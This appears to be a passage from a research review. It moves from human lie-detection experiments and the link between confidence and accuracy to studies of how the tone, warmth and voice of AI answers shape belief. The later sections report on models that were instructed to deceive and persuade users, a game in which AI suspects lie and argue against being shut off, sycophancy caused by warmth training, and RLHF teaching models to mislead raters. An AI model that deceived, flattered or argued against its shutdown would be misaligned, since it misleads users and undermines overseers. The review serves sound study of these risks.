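Bond and colleagues tested an even more useful piece of context, whether the speaker had a reason to lie. They had 32 students describe their favorite or least favorite high school course. Before each description, another student explained that one answer would let the speaker leave at once, while the other would mean watching a clock for 15 more minutes. The convenient answer was a lie for half the speakers and the truth for the other half. All 32 gave the convenient answer.

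New groups of students then judged the recordings:

| What judges received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speaker's description, with sound | 58% |
| Speaker's description, silent | 51% |
| Incentive only | 97% |
| Incentive, then description with sound | 99% |
| Incentive, then silent description | 76% |

Judges could reach 99% with little inference because the instructions told them whether the speaker was describing a favorite course. A judge who was told that it was a favorite, and then heard the speaker claim to dislike it, knew that this was a lie. The 97% is more informative because those judges had to work out what the speaker would do. They correctly assumed that hardly anyone would choose to watch the clock.

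Behavior can easily distract people from better evidence. The judges who were 76% accurate had the same information that produced 97% accuracy, but they also watched a silent video that was useless on its own. Many changed their minds because of how the speaker looked. The judges wrongly accused 29% of the honest speakers and believed 18% of the liars.

In most real cases the incentive is much less revealing. As Bond and colleagues point out, an innocent defendant in a murder trial has as much reason to deny the crime as a guilty one. Every speaker in the experiment also followed the incentive, whereas real people sometimes tell the truth against their own interest. The experiment shows that judges can make excellent use of a decisive fact, but not that such facts are usually available.

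### Whether some judges use context better than others

These experiments compared conditions, and Bond and colleagues reported no scores for individual judges. Their published confidence intervals nevertheless allow a rough estimate of how much the judges differed. In the condition with 76% accuracy, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 17.5 points among judges. Chance would produce about 10.6 points on a test of 16 statements. Removing it leaves

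√(17.5² − 10.6²) = 13.9 points

That is several times the one to four points found when judges can use only the speakers' behavior. Among judges who saw and heard the speakers but didn't know the incentive, the observed standard deviation was about 13.5 points, compared with the 12.3 that chance would produce. With 62 judges, that difference is too small to mean much.

Judges therefore seem to have differed a great deal once they had useful information. They probably differed in whether they trusted the incentive or the video, since a judge who relied entirely on the incentive would have scored about 97% and one who relied entirely on the video about 51%. Choosing the better source is a kind of skill, but it has little to do with reading faces, and a short instruction to ignore the video might remove most of the difference between judges.

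It may also not be a lasting skill. Each judge took part in one session with one kind of incentive, so someone who ignored the video might be misled by a different distraction another time. Testing the same judges on several unrelated cases, each with useful background information and a misleading speaker, would show whether some people are consistently better at using what they know.

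## Confidence and accuracy in lie judgments

Judges who are often wrong about lies might still know when they are right. A jury could then give more weight to its most confident member, but this works only if confident people are more accurate than hesitant people. An investigator could act only on their strongest suspicions, which requires the investigator's own confident decisions to be more accurate than their hesitant ones.

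### Confident judges and confident decisions

In the invented example below, three judges each assess 100 statements and rate their confidence in every decision from 0 to 10.

| | Hugo | Iris | Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Less confident 50 decisions | rated 7, 48% correct | rated 5, 54% correct | rated 3, 48% correct |
| More confident 50 decisions | rated 9, 60% correct | rated 7, 66% correct | rated 5, 60% correct |
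| Overall accuracy | 54% | 60% | 54% |

Across the three judges, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy is exactly zero. Hugo, the most confident, is no more accurate than Jack, the least confident. But all three are 12 points more accurate on the judgments they feel surer about.

The same confidence rating also corresponds to different accuracy in different judges. When Hugo and Iris both give a 7, Hugo is right 48% of the time and Iris 66%. If a researcher pools everyone's decisions by rating, accuracy is 48% at a rating of 3, 57% at 5, 57% at 7 and 60% at 9. Pooled accuracy rises 12 percentage points over six rating points, while each judge's accuracy rises that much over two.

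The same problem came up earlier in eyewitness research. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) noted that researchers had only compared witnesses with one another. In those comparisons, confidence rarely explained more than 5% of the variance in accuracy (a correlation of about .22).

### Whether confident judges are more accurate

The correlation is even smaller for lie detection. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) pooled 18 independent samples in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* and found an average correlation of .04, which was not significantly different from zero. Smith and Leach (2019) point out in *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* that past research correlated judges' average confidence with their accuracy scores, so it compared judges with one another.

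Noise in short tests weakens any measured correlation with skill, including those for age and experience. Correcting for the low reliability of accuracy scores raises the correlation between confidence and accuracy from .04 to about .11. That is still small, so confident judges have at best a slight advantage in a skill that hardly varies from judge to judge.

DePaulo and colleagues found that judges were more confident when they called a statement truthful, whether or not it was. They were also more confident when the statement was in fact true. Men were more confident than women, and people felt surer of their judgments about speakers they were close to.

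Because confidence is linked to belief, it can look useful or harmful depending on which statements a researcher examines. Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, filmed 20 Italians describing a real or invented holiday. Fifty judges each watched ten interviews. They were right 53% of the time and rated their confidence at about 7 out of 10.

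| | Accuracy | Correlation between judges' confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 46% | −.32 |
| Truths | 60% | .30 |

More confident judges did worse on lies and better on truths, as they would if they believed more people. These two correlations between confidence and accuracy would roughly cancel out over equal numbers of lies and truths. Both are imprecise because there were only 50 judges. The 95% intervals are about −.55 to −.05 for lies and .02 to .53 for truths.

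Adults judging children are a possible exception. The meta-analysis that Palo Alto University summarizes covers 45 experiments, with 7,893 adults and 1,858 children aged 3 to 15, and found a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy. The paper calls the relation "meager at best" and advises adults not to treat confidence as a strong cue.

In *Detecting Deception in Children*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Gongola (2016) suggested that children might be different because young children are bad at hiding signs that they are lying, and an adult who notices such a sign should become both more accurate and more confident. The average accuracy doesn't support this very well, since adults were right 54% of the time, the same as with adult speakers. A better explanation may be that judges differ more consistently in how well they read children than in how well they read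 adults. In the retest study described earlier, judges' scores were highly reliable for one kind of children's lie but unreliable for adults' stories. If some people really are better at judging children, differences in confidence could reflect differences in skill.

*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, an experiment on repeated interviews, found a much larger correlation of .47 among 22 interviewers. They questioned the suspects themselves, which might have given them a better sense of whether their judgments were right. But each conducted only about four interviews, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about .06 to .74. It is not surprising to find one correlation this large among many small studies.

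Comparisons between groups give no reason to trust the more confident group's judgments. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) asked police investigators and students to judge true and false confessions. The investigators were more confident, but the students were generally more accurate. *Younger and older adults' lie-detection and credibility judgments of children's coached reports* describes an experiment in which 200 adults watched videos of children aged 9 to 11. Participants aged 66 to 89 were more confident than those aged 18 to 30, but were worse at telling lies from truths and had a stronger truth bias.

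Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026), in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, compared 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults reported more confidence in their judgments (an average of 6.6 out of 10, against 5.3) but were right less often (47% of the time, against 58%). The difference in accuracy came almost entirely from the autistic adults believing more of the lies. The experiment used only four videos, two of them lies, and each person judged one, so the gap might not appear with other speakers.

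### Confidence as a habit of the judge

*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message*, a reanalysis of the Miami videos, found that differences between judges explained 46% of the variance in confidence. This was nearly four times their share of the variance in "lie" or "truth" answers. Differences between judges explained almost none of the variance in accuracy.

A share of 46% means that two confidence ratings from the same judge have a correlation of about .46. The average of a judge's ratings over 16 statements would have a reliability of about .93, compared with .13 for judge ability. One session is therefore enough to measure how confident a person tends to be, but it provides almost no information about how good that person is at catching lies.

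The Italian experiment has the same pattern, although Curci and colleagues concluded that differences between judges did not improve their statistical models of any measure. They compared models using a score called AIC, on which lower is better:

| What the model allows for | AIC for accuracy | AIC for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither judges nor speakers differing | 684 | 2,126 |
| Judges differing | 686 | 2,080 |
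| Speakers differing | 667 | 2,134 |

Allowing judges to differ clearly improved the model of confidence, while allowing speakers to differ clearly improved the model of accuracy. Neither change improved the other model. Each speaker recorded only one interview, so the improvement for accuracy may come from differences between the statements rather than between the speakers.

This makes a single confidence rating hard for others to interpret. A juror who says "I'm certain he's lying" may have unusually strong grounds or may be certain about most things. Someone who has heard the juror make many such judgments could tell the difference, but other jurors usually haven't.

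Age may contribute to overconfidence. In *High confidence, low accuracy*, the 2026 experiment with videos of people describing a picture, 109 adults aged 55 to 91 were more confident in their decisions than 221 adults aged 18 to 36, but no more accurate. The older adults also reported using fewer cues. Both groups overestimated their performance and relied more on nonverbal cues than on words. The published summary is inconsistent about whether the older adults rated their own performance lower than the younger adults rated theirs.

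Confidence can be informative even when people overestimate their performance. Hugo, in the invented example, could expect to be right 90% of the time, fall short of that, and still be more accurate on the decisions he feels surest about.

### Why surer decisions should be more accurate

Smith and Leach argue that if people can tell lies from truths at all, signal detection theory implies a relation between confidence and accuracy. The further an impression is from the judge's threshold for saying "lie", the more confident the judge should feel and the more likely the judgment is to be right.

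The size of the effect is easy to work out for an unbiased judge with perfect insight, meaning that the judge's confidence exactly follows the distance between the impression and the threshold. Impressions from truths and lies form two bell curves whose centers are *d′* apart, with the threshold halfway between them. At a distance of *x* standard deviations from the threshold, the curve on the correct side is *e*^(*d′x*) times as high as the other. With equal numbers of truths and lies,

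chance of being correct = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d′x*))

At the threshold, *x* is zero and the judge has a 50% chance of being right, however good the judge is. Two standard deviations away, the chance is 60% if *d′* is 0.2 and 88% if *d′* is 1.0. The table gives the results for whole groups of decisions.

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | All decisions | Least confident tenth | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
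| 0.06 | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 51% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 52% | 90% |

At the sensitivity typical of lie-detection experiments, about 0.2, judges who knew exactly how strong their impressions were would still be correct in only 60% of their most confident tenth of decisions. Across single decisions, the correlation between their confidence and being correct would be about .06, compared with about .25 at a sensitivity of 1.0. Even with this perfect insight, confidence can be nearly worthless for judging lies because strong impressions are themselves poor evidence.

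Real judges probably have less insight than this. If a judge's stated confidence correlates at only .5 with the strength of the impression, the 60% falls to about 57%.

The theory also explains why people feel surer when they believe someone. A judge with a truth bias has a higher threshold for calling a statement a lie, so most statements judged truthful fall well below it. With the average rates of belief in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data, the typical impression behind a "truth" decision would be 0.87 standard deviations from the threshold, compared with 0.74 for a "lie" decision. Impressions from true statements would also be slightly further from the threshold than those from lies. Both differences match what DePaulo and colleagues found, although people may also feel less sure about "lie" decisions because accusing someone is uncomfortable.

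A strong bias toward saying "lie" should also raise confidence, because it puts most impressions far from the threshold. The police investigators in the confession study tended to judge confessors guilty, but this bias can't have been the main reason they were so confident. When Kassin and colleagues told participants in a second experiment that half the confessions were true, the investigators' bias disappeared and their confidence did not fall.

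### Evidence for and against the prediction

Smith and Leach tested the prediction with a method from eyewitness research called confidence–accuracy characteristic analysis. It sorts decisions by how confident people were and calculates the share that were correct at each level. High-confidence decisions about whether someone was lying were more accurate than low-confidence ones. Smith and Leach say earlier researchers missed this by correlating averages.

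Eyewitness research gives some reason to expect such a reversal. Early comparisons between witnesses suggested that confidence was nearly useless for judging accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) later concluded that confidence and accuracy are strongly related when police use a fair lineup, test the witness's uncontaminated memory for the first time, and record the witness's confidence immediately. An identification made with high confidence under those conditions is very likely to be correct, but even high confidence can mislead if, for example, the lineup is unfair.

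But the comparison with eyewitnesses is limited, because eyewitnesses can have more information on which to base their confidence. Someone who got a good look at a thief may have a strong memory of the face, whereas a stranger's manner contains very little information about whether the stranger is lying.

In *The confidence‐accuracy relation*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) reanalyzed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants. None of the studies showed a relation between confidence and accuracy on any of the measures that earlier researchers had used.

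The choice of measure can't fully explain the conflict, because the reanalysis used more than one measure and changing the measure did not reveal a relation between confidence and accuracy. Smith and Leach are right, though, that a correlation between judges' averages doesn't show whether a judge's more confident decisions are more accurate.

The choice of measure still affects comparisons between studies. Rahnev (2025) examined measures of insight, meaning how well people's confidence separates their correct decisions from their errors. Many depended strongly on how well people performed the task, so two groups with equal insight could get different scores because one had an easier task. Most of the measures also had poor test-retest reliability, so a judge's high score in one session is weak evidence that the judge would score high in another.

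Differences in sensitivity are a more promising explanation. Smith and Leach predict a relation between confidence and accuracy only to the extent that people can tell lies from truths, so a study in which people can't is no evidence against the theory. In the Miami videos, for example, sensitivity was about 0.06, so even with perfect insight, the most confident tenth of decisions would have been only about 3 percentage points more accurate than the least confident tenth.

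The 12 studies averaged 235 participants. If each judged 16 statements, a typical study had about 3,800 decisions. The table gives a rough estimate of how often a study of this size would detect the relation, which indicates how much low sensitivity could explain.

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Insight | Correlation for single decisions | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Perfect | .06 | about 95% |
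| 0.2 | Half as good | .03 | about 45% |
| 0.06 | Perfect | .02 | about 20% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they leave out differences in how judges use the confidence scale, which would lower the correlations by about a quarter unless the analysis adjusted for them. Still, if sensitivity had been 0.2 and insight half as good as perfect, several of the 12 studies should have found a relation between confidence and accuracy. None did, so sensitivity was probably lower than usual, or judges had little insight, or both.

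The choice of speakers could also produce conflicting results. If most of the speakers in a test are mismatched, *d′* is negative and accuracy falls as confidence rises. At a *d′* of −0.2, an unbiased judge who knew exactly how strong each impression was would be right on only 40% of the most confident tenth of decisions, because those are the ones where the speaker's manner is most convincing and most misleading. A study with few speakers could therefore find a positive relation between confidence and accuracy, a negative one or none, depending on who happened to be recorded.

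The conflict is also relevant to Levine's proposal that judges do slightly better than chance because a few liars are transparent. In the earlier comparison, very cautious judges wrongly accuse only 1% of honest speakers. About 94% of their accusations would be correct if a few lies were obvious, but only about 65% if all lies were slightly unconvincing.

A difference that large should show up in judges' most confident accusations, even if their insight is imperfect, so the 12 null results suggest that those studies contained few obvious lies. Smith and Leach's result fits either explanation, because confident decisions would be more accurate under both.

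A direct test would have the same judges assess several sets of statements, some much easier than others, and rate their confidence in each judgment. Background information could make some sets easier. Blair, Levine and Shaw found 75% accuracy when judges had useful background information, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.35 for an unbiased judge. If confidence were still unrelated to accuracy on the easier sets, the judges would lack insight. If the two were related on the easier sets but not on the hard ones, weak evidence would better explain the null results.

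### Acting on a confident accusation

All the percentages so far assume that half the statements are lies. Outside the laboratory, lies may be much rarer, which would make a confident accusation more likely to be wrong.

The table applies the earlier calculation to accusations the judge feels as sure of as the most confident tenth of decisions on a balanced test. The calculation assumes the judge keeps the same threshold when lies become rarer.

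| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Accusations correct if half the statements are lies | Accusations correct if one in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 51% |

If one statement in ten is a lie, about six out of seven confident accusations by a judge with typical sensitivity would be against honest people. A much better judge's confident accusations would still be wrong about half the time. The typical judge would be right 93% of the time when confident that someone is honest, but a person who believed everyone would be right 90% of the time.

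## Experiments on how AI answers are presented

Developers can make an AI system sound more confident, friendlier or more thorough in every answer. If the content of the answers stays the same, this changes how believable the system seems, as a confident manner did for human speakers in Levine's demeanor experiments. In most experiments on AI, judges decide whether an answer is correct, not whether the system is lying. The most useful experiments measure both how much judges' belief changes and whether they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

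### When belief rises for right and wrong answers alike

Suppose a system is right at rate *p*, and judges believe its answers at rate *b* whether they are right or wrong. A judge decides correctly by believing a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so

accuracy = *pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The table applies this to 1,000 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, before and after a change in presentation makes the system more believable.

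| | Judges believe 60% | Judges believe 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers they accept | 540 | 810 |
| Right answers they reject | 360 | 90 |
| Wrong answers they accept | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers they reject | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 58% | 82% |

Accuracy rises by 24 points, but the judges now catch only 10% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. They are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because in both columns 90% of the answers they accept are right, the same as if they accepted answers at random. Accuracy improves only because the judges accept more answers from a system that is usually right. If the system were wrong more often than right, the same change would make the judges less accurate.

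Whether the change helps also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The judges accept 270 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, so they are worse off if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. This is quite possible when the question is about a drug dose, though unlikely when it is trivia.

### Expressed certainty and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 Americans estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are all several generations old now. The questions ranged widely in difficulty, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

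In the first experiment, 122 judges read the models' default explanations. The table shows how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure called AUC. Guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the AUC for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. The judges didn't see these probabilities.

| | Judges | Model's own probabilities |
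|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 59% | 78% |

Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC of 59% corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.32, not much better than the average of 0.24 for people judging lies. The models' probabilities correspond to a *d′* of about 1.0, so they contained useful information about which answers were unreliable, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

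A second experiment, with 179 judges, kept each answer fixed and varied the explanation, which began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, judges believed the answer more with each step up in stated confidence. These phrases may not account for the whole increase, because the models wrote a new explanation for each version, and the unsure ones sometimes included reasons for doubt. For one physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version suggested that the carts might then move in different directions.

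Longer explanations also made judges believe answers more. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. The added length did not help judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding length therefore acted much like increasing *b*.

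Very confident wording doesn't always persuade people more. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI response, and rated them again. The researchers had a language model rewrite each neutral response with hedges such as "I'm not sure" or confident phrases such as "undoubtedly", while keeping the content the same.

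| Wording | Average shift toward the AI's position (points) | How much people felt the AI had influenced them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 57 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 63 |
| Very confident | 13.2 | 62 |

Neutral wording moved people most, and it was the only wording that made them significantly more likely to change sides than hedged wording did. Steyvers and colleagues found that the surest wording worked best, but their middle version, "I am somewhat sure", is itself a hedge, while the neutral responses in the later experiment had no marker of certainty. Both results fit the idea that hedges lower belief and that a plain statement is already believed almost as much as wording can make it.

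Wu and colleagues also found that responses with more facts, statistics and sources moved people about 4 points further. This changes more than presentation, because added evidence gives people a reason to believe a claim. The experiment can't show whether people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct. Anything that made people believe those answers more also raised their accuracy, which was 63% before they read the responses and 80% afterwards.

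Confident wording can also affect whether people notice mistakes in an explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI verdict and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or invented a detail. The researchers swapped in words such as "might" or "definitely" to change the tone without changing the argument.

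People reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. Tone hardly affected whether they agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinize explanations less.

It is less clear that a confident tone makes people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The three rates average 46%, which is between the 58% of flawed explanations and the 16% of sound ones in which people reported errors, so the rates by tone look like averages over both kinds. A confident tone might therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some real errors. In signal detection terms, it may have raised the criterion without lowering sensitivity. However, the effect was largest for missing steps, and people caught only 39% of those on average across the three tones.

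### When uncertainty wording helps

A hedge helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's own probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. In those ratings, judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations, and their beliefs about the models' accuracy were closer to the truth.

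Knowing which answers to doubt did not help the judges answer the questions themselves. Most lacked the specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Wording that honestly expresses uncertainty is more useful to people who can look up the answer or ask someone else.

A puzzle experiment shows that the placement of hedges matters a lot. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley used recordings of people telling GPT-4.1 which piece to place next. The person giving instructions couldn't see the board, and the model often picked the wrong piece. A new group of 210 people in the UK read the conversations and decided whether to accept each move. The moves were the same in every condition. The last column below assumes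 that 36% of the moves were right, as in the set of recordings the study drew on.

| What judges saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
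| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

In the top row, judges accepted right and wrong moves equally often, almost exactly as in the belief-rate calculation. Because this system was usually wrong, its credibility made them less accurate than chance. They rated how confident it sounded at 86 out of 100.

Describing the piece helped because judges could compare it with the instruction. With well-placed hedges added, they did as well as judges who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put those hedges, which no deployed system could do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, judges did worse than with the description alone. In these recordings, that uncertainty score did not distinguish right moves from wrong ones (an AUC of 50%), and adding these hedges to the description lowered acceptance of right moves from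 79% to 60%, but of wrong moves only from 57% to 50%. Across the full set of recordings, the score was more informative (an AUC of 65%), and hedges based on it might have done better there.

Models' ordinary hedges are also unreliable, and readers who take a model's wording at face value will often be misled. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the uncertainty models express often doesn't match their internal confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models frequently use high-certainty wording in wrong answers, in several languages.

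In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words or word fragments as uncertain made people agree with the AI more. Marking the whole answer, or the links between claims, did not increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. Perhaps marking a few words makes the rest of the answer look checked, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

### Warmth changes the answers too

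In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. They tended to trust warmer chatbots more and find them more useful, but a friendly chatbot that seemed incompetent frustrated them.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether developers can make a model warmer without affecting its accuracy. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style while aiming to keep the content. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models with downloadable weights on the rewritten replies, and compared each model with its original version on questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

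Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. All the models except the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most of them had not simply lost ability. Training three of the models on cold, concise replies did not cause a similar rise in errors, so retraining alone was probably not responsible.

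Instructing a model to be warm can also reduce its accuracy, even without retraining. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes giving two of the original models written instructions to be warm. Their errors rose less consistently than with retraining, but by as much as 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

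Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but not whether readers believed them. The belief-rate calculation can illustrate what would happen if warmth affected both. Suppose warmth training lowers *p* from 90% to 82.6% and raises *b* from 60% to 90%. Judges' accuracy would rise from 58% to 76%, but they would also accept more wrong answers, 157 per 1,000 answers instead of 60, because there would be more wrong answers and judges would believe more of them.

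A warm manner is also different from agreeing with the user, although the two often occur together. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied them separately. Many people grew skeptical of a chatbot that both complimented them and changed its position to match theirs. When a chatbot changed its position in a neutral tone, people could mistake this for real support for their ideas. Flattery can therefore warn people that a system is too agreeable, and removing only the flattery can make the problem harder to notice.

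In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of the 24 novices working on machine-learning problems could not tell a very agreeable chatbot from a less agreeable one, and they rated both as similarly reliable. When the less agreeable chatbot contradicted one participant's mistaken theory about the problem, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Some others treated an upbeat tone as a sign that an answer might be wrong.

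### Voice

In an experiment reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated chatbot. Those who both heard and read its answers saw it as more humanlike than those who only read them.

Speech can also make errors harder to notice. The University of Tübingen describes an experiment in which people received information about appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms, then claimed that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard the information than when they read it. A humanlike voice may encourage people to assume they are hearing the truth, as they would in conversation. A simpler explanation is that listeners can't go back and reread a sentence. If that is the main reason, a transcript would remove much of the problem, even if the voice sounded human.

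Switching from text to speech, like adding warmth, can change the answers themselves. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026), OpenAI's speech model gpt-realtime was several percentage points less accurate on medical questions when it received and answered them as audio instead of text. An experiment that compares spoken and written answers therefore needs to use the same script for both, to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the extra errors.

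### Persuasion and the judge's own confidence

Talking with an AI system can make people much more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up, and they told the students that the advisor might not always be correct.

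In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure about. The model always argued against the student's answer, so it was right about half the time. It persuaded the student in 76% of cases when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Last question | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
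|---|---|---|
| Students' average confidence | 21% | 76% |
| Students' accuracy | 51% | 47% |

Conversations in this experiment averaged just over a minute. Hearing an argument more than tripled the students' confidence, and the model could argue for either answer about equally well.

Feedback helped students learn which models to trust. When they found out the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. Students evidently saw little in the conversations themselves to show that a model had been wrong every time.

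In two further experiments, advice given in conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which answer was correct. The AI advisors persuaded people more often than human advisors did (83% against 65%). Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The model was used to persuade people, so these figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot's explanations.

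### Judging whether a model is deceiving

Few experiments ask people to catch an AI system in deliberate deception. In *RogueAI* (2026), Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues turned the task into a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players could ask each of two suspects, both played by GPT-4.1, up to four questions. The researchers instructed one suspect to tell the truth and allowed the other to lie. They instructed both to convince the player not to shut them off.

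Players identified the deceptive suspect in 56.6% of 415 games, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If the games were independent, the 95% interval is about 52% to 61%, so players did slightly better than chance. Choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one alone, so 56.6% corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.24 for each suspect. This matches the average for people judging human lies, although the players had several answers to judge and could ask their own questions.

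Hedging and asking questions back were better clues. The deceptive suspect hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked the player three times as many questions. A simple statistical model that used such habits, along with answer length, picked the right suspect 75.6% of the time. The model was trained on other games in which the researchers had marked the deceptive suspect. This gave it an advantage over the players, who had no reason to know beforehand that these habits were signs of deception.

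Those signs come from one model, in Italian, with a particular set of instructions. Someone who learned to spot the deceptive suspect in the game might not be able to detect deception by another model, or by the same model with different instructions. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no consistent verbal signs of deception in argumentative texts once researchers separated lying from being factually wrong. Automated detectors that did well on other collections of text performed near chance on these.

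### How AI systems differ from human speakers

An AI system can give a wrong answer without lying. Lie detection researchers look for signs that speakers know they are saying something false, such as nervousness or extra mental effort. A model that has learned a false claim may state it exactly as it states true ones, so there is no deception to detect. Judges also can't easily tell a mistake from a deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students recognized that the always-wrong model was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead about equally likely as explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). The difference matters because better information might correct an honest error but wouldn't stop a system from following instructions to mislead.

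Written answers also have no face or voice, so judges can't use eye contact, fidgeting or blushing as cues. This may make little difference to their accuracy, since people who read transcripts of human speakers detect lies about as well as people who watch them. Text can still express certainty and friendliness, and its explanations can still seem plausible. Developers can adjust these qualities for every answer at once, whereas human speakers can only partly control how they come across.

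One model also produces a vast number of statements in a similar manner. If a million people each ask one question of a system that is right 90% of the time, raising *b* from 60% to 90% adds 30,000 accepted errors. A single human speaker with a misleading manner could hardly cause that many. But because people can use the same system repeatedly, they can check some of its answers and learn how often it is right about a given subject, which they can rarely do with a stranger.

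For researchers, the similarity creates the same problem as a lie-detection study with only one speaker, and adding more judges doesn't solve it. The detective game and the puzzle experiment each used a single model, so their results could be peculiar to that model. Steyvers and colleagues used three models from two companies, and judges' AUC was between 59% and 60% for all three, so their finding about default explanations is less likely to be an accident of one model's style.

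## Training AI on human approval

A model can become convincing without its developers intending it. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and if raters reward answers that merely seem right, training will produce more of those too.

### From a preference to a training signal

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) outlines the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater compares two of the model's answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula is

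chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If three out of four raters prefer A, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. The developer then has the original model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences.

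A rater's preference records which answer they chose, but not why. Suppose one answer gives the right date for a treaty in a short sentence, and another gives the wrong date in a confident, detailed paragraph. Raters who know the date will pick the first, but those who don't may pick the second. If enough of them do, the reward model will learn to score confident, detailed paragraphs highly on any topic.

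In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a hurried rater approves of it, and how highly an automated stand-in for the rater scores it. Training directly raises only the automated score. It improves correctness only to the extent that the stand-in agrees with raters and raters recognize correct answers.

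### How selection divides between truth and credibility

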